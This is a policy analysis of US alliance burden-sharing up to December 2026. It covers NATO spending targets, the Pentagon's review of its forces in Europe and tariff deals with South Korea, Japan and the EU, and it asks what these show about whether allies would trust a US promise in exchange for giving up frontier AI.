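At their summit in The Hague in June 2025, NATO's leaders agreed to spend 5% of GDP a year on defence and security by 2035. At least 3.5% is to go to core defence, which covers armed forces, weapons and military aid to Ukraine. Up to 1.5% may go to related needs such as protecting infrastructure and computer networks, preparing civilians for emergencies and supporting the defence industry. The 1.5% portion is much easier to meet, since governments can count some bridges and ports they would have built anyway. Members agreed to review the spending path in 2029, after Trump's term ends. Spain said it could meet its military obligations with about 2.1% and did not regard itself as bound by the higher figure.

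NATO estimated in August 2025 that all members had finally reached 2% of GDP on core defence, but only Poland (4.48%), Lithuania (4.00%) and Latvia (3.73%) had passed the 3.5% target. The European allies and Canada together spent 2.27%, and the United States spent 3.22%.

Spending then rose quickly. NATO leaders said in their Ankara declaration of 8 July 2026 that core spending by European allies and Canada had increased by more than $139 billion in 2025. They also announced over $50 billion of new weapons purchases and pledged €70 billion in military support for Ukraine in 2026 and at least as much in 2027. European allies and Canada now finance most of the military aid to Ukraine. Americans who had complained for decades that Europe would not pay for security in its own neighbourhood had largely got what they wanted there.

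In the same declaration, the member governments, including Trump's, reaffirmed their "ironclad commitment" to collective defence under Article 5. This was the formal promise that allies had hoped for, but the word "ironclad" does not reduce the discretion that the article leaves to each member. The declaration also contains no figure for American troops in Europe and no commitment about the Pentagon review then under way. Nearly all of its figures concern money, most of it European and Canadian.

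### The quarrel over Iran

During the war with Iran, Washington demanded that allies support the war, in addition to its demands about their budgets. NATO's treaty does not oblige members to join a war that one of them starts in the Middle East. Breaking Defense's *Hegseth announces six-month review of US force posture in Europe* (2026) reported that European leaders also complained that Washington had not consulted them beforehand.

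Washington mainly needed the use of allies' bases and airspace, and *'European Hunger Games'* (Cook, 2026) describes how their responses differed. In March 2026 Italy stopped American bombers on their way to the Middle East from landing at Sigonella in Sicily, reportedly because nobody had asked permission. Britain at first allowed only a narrow set of defensive operations from its bases, then let American forces use them to hit Iranian missile sites and other weapons that threatened shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. Spain barred American jets and refuelling aircraft involved in the war from the bases at Rota and Morón and closed its airspace to them. Trump called Spain "terrible" and threatened to cut off trade.

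The punishment included troop withdrawals. Trump promised to reduce American forces in Germany after arguing publicly with Chancellor Friedrich Merz over Merz's comments on the war, and in May the Pentagon announced that about 5,000 soldiers would leave. The Republican chairmen of both armed services committees in Congress said they were "concerned", according to CBS News (2026). *Rubio ratchets up pressure on NATO at key summit* (Noury, 2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio questioned the same month whether NATO was still relevant, after allies declined to back the operation.

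Trump had already threatened allies over something other than defence budgets in January, when he announced tariffs on European countries that opposed his effort to acquire Greenland. But with Germany he used the presence of American troops as leverage, and those troops are part of the security guarantee itself. Germany faced Snyder's trade-off between entrapment and abandonment much as South Korea did.

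The quarrel also hid how much Europe helped. The American campaign relied heavily on European bases and on permission to fly over allied territory. Defence spending figures do not include this support, although the war would have been considerably harder for the Pentagon to fight without it.

### Smaller pledges and a review of the troops

In May 2026 the United States told its allies that it would pledge fewer forces to the NATO Force Model, the pool of units that members promise to make available to NATO commanders in a crisis. Washington did not publish the details. *Europeans to fill almost all gaps left by US in NATO defense* (Siebold, 2026) reports the figures, which a military source gave to Reuters.

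| American forces pledged to NATO | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| F-15 and F-15E fighters | about 150 | 99 |
| Refuelling aircraft | 79 | 63 |
| Maritime patrol aircraft | 26 | 15 |
| Large surveillance and attack drones | 24 | 12 |
| Destroyers | 17 | 9 |
| Aircraft carriers | 2 | 1 |
| Strategic bombers | 2 | 1 |
| Submarines with cruise missiles | 1 | 0 |

Mark Rutte denied that the United States was pulling away. He said in Hürriyet Daily News' *US not 'pulling away' from allies by cutting NATO commitments* that the change concerned who would do what if NATO activated its defence plans more than where forces were at the moment. He is right that a destroyer removed from the list could still sail to Europe, but the list is as close as the alliance comes to writing down how much help the United States would send, and the number of destroyers on it fell by almost half.

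General Alexus Grynkewich, the American commander of NATO's forces in Europe, said that European allies had largely filled the gaps "in a matter of weeks". Siebold's figures include eight destroyers, which take far longer than that to build, so Europeans must mostly have pledged ships and aircraft they already had. Those pledges make the plans complete again on paper but do not increase the total number of ships and aircraft. NATO still could not replace the missing strategic bomber, and its planners were looking for other weapons that could have the same effect.

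On 18 June, three weeks before the Ankara summit, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a six-month review of American forces and bases in Europe. He told NATO's defence ministers that the review should ensure the alliance was moving "fast and irreversibly toward Europe leading", free American forces for needs elsewhere, and make access to European bases and airspace "clearly delineated and assured". He called allies' response to the Iran war "shameful". Vandiver (2026), in *Hegseth puts allies on notice as Pentagon eyes new Europe force posture*, reported that future deployments could depend on how far allies aligned with the Pentagon's priorities, including Iran. Hegseth also threatened to withhold some of the American contribution to NATO's budget if "free riding" allies missed their spending targets, according to The Express Tribune's *Hegseth announces review of US troops in Europe,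 scorns some allies* (2026).

Rutte accepted all this without complaint. In remarks that NATO (2026) published the same day, he called it prudent to check that forces were in the right places and said the United States had expressed strong commitment.

In August the Pentagon sent allies a questionnaire. Officials who had seen it told Cook that it covered military spending, defence industry and what each country could contribute to joint operations. An American officer said it also covered whether allies would let US forces operate from their bases, and on what conditions. Several Europeans said the Pentagon could easily have got the same information through NATO. If so, the questionnaire was partly a way to make each government state its case to Washington separately. Al-Monitor (2026) asked whether the review was a real consultation, a symbolic gesture or a negotiating tactic.

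Allies did compete for American troops. Vytautas Leškevičius, a former Lithuanian ambassador to NATO, had warned in May of a European "Hunger Games" over them. Poland and Romania argued that they were the best places to station the troops, and Estonia found itself competing with Lithuania. Countries bordering Russia offered to pay some of the costs. This is hard to reconcile with Olson and Zeckhauser's assumption that protecting one ally takes nothing away from another. The threat of American retaliation may protect all allies at once, but a brigade stationed in Lithuania can't also be stationed in Estonia, and governments plainly believe that the troops' location matters.

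The likely cut to American forces in Europe has shrunk a great deal. In September NBC reported options to withdraw 25,000 to 40,000 of the roughly 80,000 American troops there (Großwald, *Pentagon Options Would Withdraw 25,000 to 40,000 US Troops From Europe*, 2026). By mid-November allies expected a reduction of only about 5,000, mostly from Germany, with reinforcements on the eastern flank (The Straits Times, *Pentagon eyes smaller troop cuts across Europe in reversal*, 2026). Officials said the change came because Washington was pleased with the rise in European spending and Pentagon leaders had realised how much they depended on forces in Europe to fight in the Middle East.

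Congress has limited troop cuts in Europe, but the limit is weaker than it first appears. A law passed in 2025 bars the Pentagon from going below 76,000 troops there unless it first consults allies and analyses the risks in detail. It puts similar conditions on giving up bases or removing major equipment. The review includes both a risk assessment by Grynkewich and written replies from allies, so the administration could argue that it has met the law's requirements. Großwald also points out that Congress attached the floor to funds for the 2026 fiscal year, which ended on 30 September, so its force since then depends on the terms lawmakers attach to later funds. Democrats, who won both houses in November, will control those funds from January and could make large troop cuts difficult.

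Withdrawing 5,000 troops from exactly 80,000 would leave 75,000, just under the legal floor. But 80,000 is a rounded figure, so nobody outside the Pentagon can say for certain whether the expected cut would take the total below that floor.

The review had not reported by 2 December. Hegseth was due to give Trump his recommendations on 1 December, but several European officials told Cook that this had been delayed. The six-month period that Hegseth announced ends on 18 December, so the Pentagon could still finish on time. Trump will make the final decision.

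### What Trump and Rubio said in December

In the first week of December, the secretary of state gave allies some reassurance and the president gave them rather less. Rubio attended a meeting of NATO foreign ministers in Brussels on 2 December. Semblen's *Rubio attends NATO foreign ministers' meeting in Brussels* (2026), a digest of press coverage, records him saying that the review was not ready, that the United States was consulting allies so that there would be "no surprises", and that the aim was to modernise NATO, not weaken it. A senior State Department official added that the United States was "not stepping back from Europe".

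On the same day, reporters asked Trump whether the United States was ready to defend its allies under Article 5. Zakharova (2026), writing for the Russian state broadcaster's news site in *Трамп не дал прямого ответа на вопрос о готовности защищать страны НАТО*, reports that he replied that they knew what had to be done and that NATO had become a completely different organisation. He added that members used to spend too little, that Washington had supported the alliance on very unfair terms, and that members had raised their spending to 5% of GDP after he intervened. A Russian state outlet has an obvious interest in making NATO look weak, but the Ukrainian news agency UNN also reported, in *Чи вступлять США у війну з рф у разі нападу* (2026), that Trump had not answered the question and had stressed costs.

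The allies have promised to reach 5% by 2035, and most are far from it. Trump's answer is more revealing because he mistakenly thought they had all paid in full. If he were simply offering protection in return for payment, he should have said yes, but he did not. His reply was unscripted, and his officials have repeatedly affirmed the commitment, so it would be wrong to treat it as a change of policy. Allies may still give it some weight, because in a crisis the decision would be his.

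On 20 November two Russian missiles and a jet-powered drone came down in Poland, according to ForUA's *Трамп переклав на Польщу відповідальність за рішення збивати російські ракети* (2026). At the Brussels meeting, Polish foreign minister Radosław Sikorski asked NATO to consider shooting down Russian missiles and drones that threatened the alliance. Warsaw wanted to be able to do this over Ukraine, before they crossed the border. Rutte said there was no consensus, but Rubio said that any country under fire had a right to shoot the missile down. He added that doing so over Ukraine would need Ukrainian cooperation, and that he did not see why this should be controversial.

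Euronews' *Trump says it's up to Poland whether to shoot down Russian missiles* (2026) reported on 4 December that Trump had left the decision to the states concerned. He also praised Poland's president. Polish officials could take this as permission, which not every American president would have given them. But giving permission requires little of Washington. Trump's answer leaves open the harder question for Warsaw, which is what the United States would do if Poland shot down a missile over Ukraine and Russia hit a Polish air-defence battery in return. He could still say that because the decision was Poland's, the consequences are too.

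### The same demands in Asia

Japan and South Korea never signed the Hague pledge, but Washington has applied it to them. In his February speech, Colby called the 3.5% and 5% targets "a new global standard for our allies around the world".

Japan kept its defence budget near 1% of GDP for decades. In 2022 it promised to reach 2% by fiscal year 2027, and Takaichi's government later brought the target forward to the year ending in March 2026. In June 2025, before Japan had reached 2%, the Financial Times reported that American officials were asking for 3.5% and that Japan had called off a meeting of the two countries' foreign and defence ministers in response.

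South Korea went further to meet the demand. In a joint statement in November 2025, it said it planned to raise its defence spending from about 2.3% of GDP to 3.5% as soon as possible. It also committed to buy $25 billion of American military equipment by 2030 and planned to provide $33 billion in support for US forces on its soil. In return, Washington reaffirmed its nuclear protection and approved a South Korean plan to build nuclear-powered submarines, which Seoul had wanted for years. Congress also set a floor of 28,500 American troops in South Korea, with exceptions like those for Europe. South Korea still faced the cut to the annual exercises when it held back over Iran.

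Both countries also share the direct cost of hosting American troops, paying for local workers, construction and supplies under multi-year agreements. These payments are a useful guide to how stable a price can be. Under a deal reached in October 2024, South Korea pays about 1.52 trillion won, or a little over $1 billion, for 2026, and the payment then rises with consumer prices until 2030, by no more than 5% a year. Days after the two governments announced the deal, Trump, then a candidate, said that South Korea would be paying $10 billion a year if he were in office. Japan pays about 211 billion yen a year under an agreement that expires in March 2027.

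These sums are small beside what Trump asked for in his first term. John Bolton, then his national security adviser, later wrote that Trump wanted $8 billion a year from Japan, about four times what it was paying, and $5 billion from South Korea, about five times what it was paying. Seoul held out, its agreement lapsed for more than a year, and in 2021 it settled with the Biden administration for an increase of about 14%. An ally that had agreed to the first figure would have paid several billion dollars more for the same troops. Governments therefore have a reason to delay when Washington demands money, and they have also learned that a bargain with one president may not satisfy the next.

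### The case for stronger allies

The administration denies that any of this weakens the alliance and says the old promise was becoming unbelievable. Colby argues that enemies could attack in several regions at once, perhaps by agreement or because one saw the United States busy elsewhere. American forces could not then be the main defenders of Europe while also doing the decisive fighting in the Pacific. Moscow and Beijing could see through a promise to do both, and repeating it would encourage Europeans to rely on help that might not come.

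If Europeans supplied most of the conventional forces, Washington could promise less and keep its promises more easily. Colby told ministers that American conventional help would continue "in a more limited and focused fashion". Russia would face a European army that could stop an invasion whether or not an American president chose to help. American voters might also support the alliance for longer if they thought the costs were shared fairly.

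This is a serious argument. Higher European spending addresses the doubt about ability and makes less depend on one person's willingness. On these points, a Europe that spends 3.5% of GDP on its own forces is safer than one that spends 2%, whatever Washington's motives.

But it shows that NATO as a whole can become more credible while the American part of it shrinks, and the distinction matters to an ally deciding how much to concede to Washington. The better the plan works, the less Europe needs the American guarantee. The danger is greatest after American forces have left and before their replacements are ready. Burchell (2026), in *The Europe Force Posture Review and the Transition to NATO 3.0*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, sees closing those gaps without losing the alliance's cohesion as the main challenge. Colby's reasoning does not require punishing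 Germany for its chancellor's opinions about Iran, and doing so adds uncertainty without increasing Europe's forces.

### What allies got for their money

The best evidence that allies can secure American protection by spending more on defence is Washington's apparent decision to withdraw 5,000 troops instead of 25,000. Unnamed officials, who were well placed to know, gave higher European budgets as one of the reasons. But the other reason, the usefulness of European bases in the Iran war, could explain the change even if Washington was not rewarding higher spending. Wes Streeting, the British defence secretary, thought after visiting Washington in October that the administration was looking at the matter "sort of nakedly through the lens of US interest".

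Higher defence spending has not consistently protected allies from American troop cuts. Germany changed its constitution in 2025 so that it could borrow more for defence, and Colby praised allies that had taken such steps when he addressed NATO's ambassadors in August 2026. Germany will still bear most of the expected cut. Poland spends a larger share of its income on defence than any other member, yet an American armoured brigade of about 4,000 soldiers did not arrive there in May as planned. Poland may still gain if the review favours the eastern flank. Spain rejected the spending target and closed its bases to the war, but by the beginning of December the Pentagon had announced no withdrawal from Spain. The value of the port at Rota to the US Navy probably protects Spain more than its defence budget does.

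These are only a few cases, and nobody can know what Washington would have done if Europe had refused to spend. Perhaps all 25,000 would have gone. Still, American deployments seem to depend first on American military needs, second on the president's quarrels, and only slightly on allied spending.

It is also less clear than critics suggest whether each payment leads to a further demand. NATO's spending target rose from 2% to 5% in eleven years, and Prokerala's *Rubio to press NATO on defence burden-sharing* (2026) reports that after Trump met Rutte in Florida on 25 November 2026, their joint statement mentioned talks on further increases in defence spending. Those increases may only have been the ones needed to reach the 5% that allies have already accepted. Russia also launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine between the two targets, and many Europeans would have wanted larger armies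 after that under any American president.

The stronger evidence of rising demands concerns allies' conduct. Neither the Hague pledge nor South Korea's promise of 3.5% settled what an ally owed when Washington went to war with Iran. Each government found that its spending did not excuse it from the next request. In his August speech, Colby thanked allies for making real sacrifices but then ruled out "a return to an idle reassurance of the past". Together with the questionnaire, this suggests that Washington regards meeting the spending target as the start of an ally's obligations.

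Allies have mostly paid anyway, but this does not mean they would give up frontier AI under similar pressure, because the two concessions leave an ally in very different positions if Washington fails to protect it. Poland can use its new tanks whether or not the Americans come, so defence spending is also insurance against a broken promise, and the less a government trusts Washington, the more reason it has to spend. A government that gave up frontier AI in return for protection, and then did not get the protection, would have neither. Doubt about the United States can therefore make allies more willing to meet its spending demands and less willing to give up frontier AI at its request.

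## Tariffs on allies and what they reveal about other promises

Since April 2025, Washington has raised tariffs on nearly all its allies, made deals with most of the large ones and then threatened several of them again. None of this breaks a defence treaty, but the trade deals are recent American promises that specify rates and sums, so anyone can check how well Washington has kept them.

### Penalising an ally

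Issue linkage means making a concession or penalty in one field depend on behaviour in another, such as tying tariffs to defence. It can help both sides. Two governments that cannot agree on beef or military bases separately may agree on both together if one cares mainly about beef and the other mainly about bases. Linkage becomes coercive when a government threatens to take away something its partner already has, such as access to its market, unless the partner gives way on an unrelated matter.

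A tariff on an ally weakens one's own side because it makes the ally poorer, an effect that may be the purpose of a tariff on a rival. Joanne Gowa, an American political scientist, argued in *Allies, Adversaries, and International Trade* (1994) that both countries gain from trade and can spend some of the gain on arms, so a government should prefer to trade with its friends. An American tariff on Korean cars leaves Seoul with less money for the larger defence budget that Washington also wants.

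Threats tend to work better on allies than on adversaries. In *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), Daniel Drezner argued that a government resists economic pressure when it expects more quarrels with the country applying it, since each concession leaves it weaker for the next one. Allies expect few quarrels, so they are more willing to concede. This advantage depends on that expectation, and an ally that gets a new demand every few months has good reason to bargain as hard as an adversary would.

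### The tariff record since April 2025

On 2 April 2025 Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs of at least 10% on imports from every trading partner, with 20% for the European Union, 24% for Japan and 25% for South Korea. He declared the trade deficit a national emergency and relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets a president restrict foreign transactions after such a declaration.

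The new tariffs applied regardless of existing trade agreements, as Chief Justice John Roberts later noted in the US Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). South Korea's free trade agreement with the United States, in force since 2012, had removed nearly all tariffs between the two countries, and Trump himself had renegotiated it in 2018. Japan had signed a narrower agreement with him in 2019, and its government understood that he would not put new tariffs on Japanese cars. On 3 April 2025 he put an extra 25% tariff on imported cars, including Japan's, under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which covers imports that threaten national security.

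Trump suspended most of the higher reciprocal rates within a week, and in July Japan, South Korea and the EU all reached deals with him that set a 15% tariff on most of their goods, including cars. Japan pledged $550 billion for investments in the United States, with Trump making the final choice of projects, and South Korea pledged $350 billion. The EU agreed to abolish its tariffs on American industrial goods. It also said it intended to buy $750 billion of American energy and at least $40 billion of American AI chips, and that its companies were expected to invest $600 billion. The European figures were looser commitments than the Asian ones because Brussels cannot order private firms to buy gas or build factories. None of the three put retaliatory tariffs into effect.

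The European deals were less than a year old when Trump threatened new tariffs over Greenland. On 17 January 2026 he announced a 10% tariff on goods from Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Finland, Germany, France, the Netherlands and Britain, to start on 1 February, rise to 25% on 1 June and last until the United States had a deal to buy Greenland. All eight countries are NATO members, and they had sent small numbers of soldiers to the island to show support for Denmark. The threat contradicted existing deals with every country but Norway, since the EU's 15% ceiling covered six of them and Britain had its own deal.

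European governments discussed retaliating, and the European Parliament froze its work on approving the EU's deal. On 21 January, after meeting Mark Rutte in Davos, Trump said they had the framework of an agreement on Greenland and the Arctic, and he dropped the tariffs. The dispute lasted four days, and no importer paid anything. Share prices had fallen sharply the day before, so it is hard to say how much European firmness influenced his decision. The tariff threat may still have done lasting damage, because Washington had used it to try to get territory from an ally.

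A month later, on 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that IEEPA, the law used to justify the reciprocal tariffs, does not authorise a president to impose tariffs. The Court reasoned that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and that a power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to tax them. No president had used IEEPA for tariffs in the law's first half-century. The ruling did not affect tariffs under other laws, including those on cars.

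Trump responded with a 10% tariff on imports from around the world under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, the American Society of International Law reported. Section 122 tariffs expire after 150 days unless Congress extends them. During that period, Japan faced much the same general tariff as countries that had promised nothing.

The administration used the time to prepare replacements under Section 301 of the same act, which allows tariffs against foreign practices that an investigation finds unreasonable and harmful to American commerce. One investigation examined whether 60 economies did enough to keep out goods made with forced labour. The resulting tariffs took effect on 24 July, the minute the Section 122 tariff expired. According to *美, 韓에 강제노동 301조 관세 12.5% 적용…기존 관세 포함(종합)* (이, 2026), goods from Japan and South Korea now face a 12.5% tariff including the ordinary duty, and goods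 from the EU face 10% including it. Goods from India, which had no trade deal, face 10% on top of the ordinary duty. On a product with an ordinary duty of 2%, the total is therefore 12% for an Indian exporter and 12.5% for a Korean one. At least on such products, South Korea's $350 billion had gained it no tariff advantage over India. Australia's trade minister called the new tariffs "completely unjustified", according to AP's *US tariff hikes linked to claims of foreign forced labor* (2026).

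A separate investigation accused 16 economies of building more factories than demand justified. On 25 November 2026 the US Trade Representative (USTR), Jamieson Greer, proposed tariffs on 14 of them, including China, Japan, South Korea and the EU. Reuters' *US proposes tariffs over excess production, retains 15% cap* (2026) reported that the proposal keeps the negotiated 15% ceiling for the EU, Japan and South Korea. The tariffs cannot take effect until after a public hearing on 25 January 2027.

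| General US tariff on most goods | Legal basis | EU | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced April 2025 | IEEPA | 20% | 24% | 25% |
| Deals of July 2025 | IEEPA | 15% in total | 15% in total | 15% in total |
| From February 2026 | Section 122 | 10% plus ordinary duty | 10% plus ordinary duty | 10% plus ordinary duty |
| From July 2026 | Section 301 (forced labour) | 10% in total | 12.5% in total | 12.5% in total |
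| Proposed November 2026 | Section 301 (excess capacity) | 15% in total | 15% in total | 15% in total |

Greer said the administration was "sticking to" the deals because they helped address excess capacity. He deserves some credit, because the court had removed the legal basis of the original bargain and Section 301 sets no maximum rate, so Washington could have proposed 25% for every country. Indian goods would face a 17% tariff if India reached a deal and 25% if it did not.

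But the ceilings are conditional. Ventura (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Unveils New Tariffs for China, the European Union, and More* that the EU's rate could rise to 20% if it fails to honour existing agreements. South Korea's could return to 25%, the rate it faced before it signed any agreement.

### South Korea's deal from signature to December 2026

The United States and South Korea announced their deal on 30 July 2025 and soon disagreed about what it meant. On 25 August Trump told reporters "I hear they want to renegotiate the deal", according to The American Presidency Project's *Remarks Prior to a Meeting With President Lee Jae-myung of South Korea* (2025). South Korea had agreed to provide a sum close to a fifth of its annual output, and it feared that raising so many dollars quickly would sharply weaken its currency.

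The White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump's Meeting* (2025), published that November, contains the final terms. South Korea would put $150 billion into shipbuilding and $200 billion into other industries, but would not have to provide more than $20 billion in any year. Washington would charge a 15% tariff on most Korean goods and cut its tariff on Korean cars to the same level. The fact sheet also contains the two countries' defence pledges, so a trade dispute could easily affect those too.

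Washington lowered its tariff on South Korean cars once Seoul had sent the investment bill to parliament in late November. On 26 January 2026, five days after dropping the Greenland tariffs, Trump announced he was raising the rate on South Korea to 25% because the National Assembly had not yet passed the bill. The White House had not ordered the increase by that evening, according to the Oman Observer's *Trump says he will raise tariffs on South Korea* (2026). The German broadcaster DW reported that Vice President JD Vance warned the South Korean prime minister the next day against "penalizing" American technology companies. South Korean police were investigating a data breach at one such company, the online retailer Coupang.

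The Supreme Court's ruling gave Seoul an excuse to back out, but the Assembly passed the bill on 12 March by 226 votes to 8 (JURIST, *South Korea commits $350 billion to US strategic industries*, 2026). Washington still had leverage because the tariff on cars, South Korea's largest export to the United States, rests on Section 232. If Seoul had reneged, Trump could have put that tariff back to 25% without using IEEPA. Reuters' *S. Korea Honors $350 Billion US Investment Pledge Despite Nixing of Tariffs* (2026) therefore overstated the ruling's effect when it described the leverage behind the pledge as nullified.

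Agreeing to pay did not end US pressure on South Korea. The day before the vote, USTR (2026) had opened its investigation into excess capacity, which covered South Korea. In September a Korean lawmaker said Washington was pressing for more than the agreed $350 billion, according to Yonhap's *US pressing Seoul to expand investment beyond promised $350 billion* (2026). The American side wanted money for nuclear reactors, a gas-fired power plant in Texas and a gas pipeline in Alaska, which would together cost more than the $200 billion set aside for such projects.

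Seoul confirmed the Texas plant on 22 September. *South Korea confirms first project under $350 billion US investment pact* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2026) reported that by then American complaints covered the slow pace of investment, the treatment of Coupang and South Korea's failure to help in the war with Iran.

South Korea made its first payment, $2.4 billion, around the beginning of October. On 2 October Trump threatened to charge the country more if it did not join the Alaska project. *Korea begins US investment but trade pressure persists* (Ko, 2026) describes this as a threat to double tariffs, but Trump said only that he would "double it up" and did not specify what he would double (Korea Pro, *Trump's Alaska LNG threat tests South Korea's US investment safeguards*, 2026).

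The November proposal added a complaint about South Korea's industrial policy. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea challenges US claims of state-led overcapacity* that the American investigators objected to a planned semiconductor cluster in the south-west of the country, state support for carmakers and a surplus of petrochemicals. The tariff rate could rise to 25% if talks fail or South Korea does not keep its commitments. Seoul rejected the findings and said it planned no major changes, but its industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, thought keeping the 15% rate would be "more than a good result". On 1 December officials and company representatives were still working out how to respond, according to Yonhap's *Govt, industry discuss US tariffs targeting excess capacity* (2026).

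The deal has therefore protected South Korea's general tariff rate so far, but it has not prevented new demands, several of which have some basis in the text. The fact sheet commits both countries not to discriminate against American digital companies, which covers the complaint about Coupang only on a broad reading. It also commits them to keep out goods made with forced labour, the subject of the July tariffs. It lists energy as a sector for Korean investment, so the Alaska request was at least permissible. But it does not oblige South Korea to help fight Iran or to build fewer chip factories at home.

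South Korea also gave Washington reason to complain. It took more than seven months to pass the law, and by early October 2026 it had paid less than 1% of what it had pledged. Japan moved faster, announcing its first investment projects before Prime Minister Takaichi's visit to Washington in March (Bloomberg Government, *How Japan and South Korea Plan to Invest $900 Billion in US*, 2026). It still got the same 12.5% tariff in July and the same 15% ceiling in November as South Korea. Its only visible reward is that the rate it would face if things went wrong is lower than South Korea's (이, *美, 한국 제조업 제품에 '과잉생산 관세' 15% 제안…최대 25% 인상 가능성도*, 2026).

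### Whether trade says anything about war

Many commentators assume that a government that treats allies badly over trade will also desert them in war. This assumption depends on a broader belief that states judge one another's promises by past behaviour, and political scientists have argued for thirty years about whether they do.

Jonathan Mercer's *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) starts from a finding in psychology that people tend to attribute behaviour they dislike to the other person's character, and behaviour they like to circumstances. Only an explanation by character gives them a reason to expect the same behaviour next time. If a rival backs down in a crisis, its opponent is pleased, attributes the retreat to circumstances and does not count on another one. If the rival stands firm, the opponent is displeased and concludes that the rival is stubborn by nature. Rivals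 can therefore easily get a reputation for resolve but hardly ever one for weakness.

Mercer tested this on diplomatic records from the crises over Morocco in 1905–06 and 1911 and Bosnia in 1908–09, before the First World War. He concluded that states should not fight merely to protect their reputation, because they cannot control what others infer from their conduct.

Critics of the idea that reputation matters often cite Mercer, but Mercer's theory still allows an ally to get a reputation for unreliability. It holds that a country attributes an ally's behavior to character when the ally lets it down, and to circumstances when the ally keeps its word. This implies that South Koreans would blame the tariff threats on the American character and give Washington little credit for keeping to the 15% ceiling.

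Daryl Press was more sceptical. His *Calculating Credibility* (2005) compares two explanations of how leaders judge a threat. They might look at whether the other side carried out earlier threats, or at whether it has the power to act now and enough at stake to want to. Press read the records of German deliberations about Britain and France before the Second World War, and of American and British deliberations about the Soviet Union during the crises over Berlin and Cuba.

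The most striking case is Berlin, which the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev repeatedly told the Western powers to leave between 1958 and 1961, setting deadlines and letting each one pass. If past conduct determined credibility, Western officials should have stopped believing him, but Press found that they took Soviet threats more seriously as the Soviet nuclear arsenal grew. The obvious counterexample is Hitler, who told his generals in August 1939 that his enemies were "little worms" and that he had seen them at Munich, but Press pointed out that his case for war rested mostly on British and French military weakness.

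Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo argued in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) that this method was bound to miss much of the effect. Historians study only the crises that happened, but a state with a reputation for firmness will often not be challenged at all. A government that challenges it anyway has already taken that reputation into account, so its officials spend their meetings on what is new, such as troop movements, and reputation looks irrelevant in the records.

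Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo therefore used data on militarised disputes between states since the nineteenth century to test whether a country's conduct in past disputes predicted whether others would start new ones with it. Countries that had backed down were more likely to be challenged again than countries that had stood firm. The statistics cannot fully rule out that some countries both backed down and attracted challengers because they were weak in ways the data do not capture. Still, the selection problem is real, and their evidence covers far more cases than Mercer's or Press's. Past behaviour probably does affect credibility, though less than power and interests do once a crisis has begun.

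All this research concerns military resolve, mostly as adversaries see it. Using tariffs to predict how a state would act in a war also requires assuming that a reputation carries over from one field to another. George Downs and Michael Jones doubted this in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* (2002), arguing that a state has several reputations. When it breaks an agreement, others should lose trust in its remaining agreements only if the same pressures would strain them and the state values them no more than the one it broke. A government that misses a debt payment in a recession becomes a worse credit risk, but few people conclude that it would abandon an ally.

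On this account, the tariffs are weak evidence about whether the United States would defend South Korea. Trump wanted to protect American industry, raise revenue and attract investment, and these aims would matter little if North Korea invaded. South Koreans seem to have seen it this way in early 2026. The Asan Institute's poll, which found record support for the alliance, began less than two weeks after Trump announced the return to 25% tariffs.

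The separation works only while Washington keeps trade and security apart, and it often has not. American officials complained about Iran while bargaining over investment, and Trump ordered troops out of Germany after a quarrel with its chancellor. When a protector threatens to restrict trade because of a war or to withdraw troops because of a remark, an ally can reasonably suspect that an unmet demand in one field will affect the other. The ally can then learn little from the tariff record about how the United States would act if the ally were attacked, but more about what Washington might demand in return for protection in peacetime.

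### The better comparison for a promise about AI

An ally that agreed to forgo frontier AI would want assured access to American models or chips in return. Washington could break that promise in small, reversible steps: delaying a licence, raising a price, reserving the newest model for American customers or adding an unrelated condition. It could then dispute that it had broken anything. No American soldier's life would depend on the choice, as it would in a decision about whether to fight for an ally. A president can also make such decisions every week, while NATO has invoked Article 5 only once, after the attacks of September 2001.

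The tariff record is therefore relevant under the test that Downs and Jones proposed, because the pressures that strain a trade deal would also strain an access deal. American companies want an advantage over foreign competitors, and a president looking for leverage will notice that an ally depends on something he controls. If computing power were scarce, American firms would also want it first. The Korean case is already a warning, because Washington treated an ally's plan to build more chips at home as grounds for a tariff.

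Washington used a national security law to put tariffs on cars from Japan and South Korea, so calling something a security matter does not guarantee allies better treatment. It might still treat advanced AI as a security matter and keep its promises about AI as carefully as it has kept its nuclear ones.

Press's approach, which ignores the past, is hardly more reassuring. Under it, an ally would consider what Washington would gain or lose by cutting off access to American AI. At present Washington would lose a good deal, because it wants allies to buy that AI and they could turn to other suppliers or build their own. Once an ally had kept its side of the bargain by giving up its frontier programme, it would have fewer alternatives. The United States would then lose less by pressuring it and have more incentive to break its own promise.

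Washington kept the 15% tariff ceiling through a defeat in court and two changes of legal basis, but it made further demands on matters that the deal covered vaguely or not at all. If it promised allies access to frontier AI models, it might likewise leave the models available but keep worsening the terms. The tariff record suggests that outright refusal is not the most likely way for such a promise to fail.

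South Korea could at least respond by paying slowly. In October 2026 it still held more than 99% of the money it had promised, and Washington had to keep bargaining for it. An ally that closed its frontier laboratories at the start would already have kept most of its side of the deal. It could threaten to reopen them, but its researchers might have left by then, and it would need chips that Washington could help withhold.

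## Nuclear restraint as a test of the bargain

Washington has asked allies to forgo a powerful technology before. West Germany, Japan and South Korea all joined the NPT while American forces protected them, and none of them has built a nuclear weapon. Their record is the main historical reason to expect that American protection could also persuade allies to forgo frontier AI. But all three had taken steps towards nuclear weapons or kept open the option of making them, and scholars still disagree about whether American reassurance, American threats or the allies' own politics stopped them from building any.

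### What the statistics can show

American protection did not stop allies from considering nuclear weapons. Lanoszka (2018), in *Atomic Assurance*, counts about thirty states that at least considered getting them after 1945, more than half of them aligned with the United States. By the 1970s, five of Washington's fourteen NATO allies had done so, compared with one of Moscow's seven Warsaw Pact allies. Only two US treaty allies, Britain and France, have their own arsenals. Vipin Narang, a former Pentagon official, told Jordan Schneider of the podcast ChinaTalk in 2025 that only France built its arsenal because it doubted American protection, though Lanoszka would add Britain.

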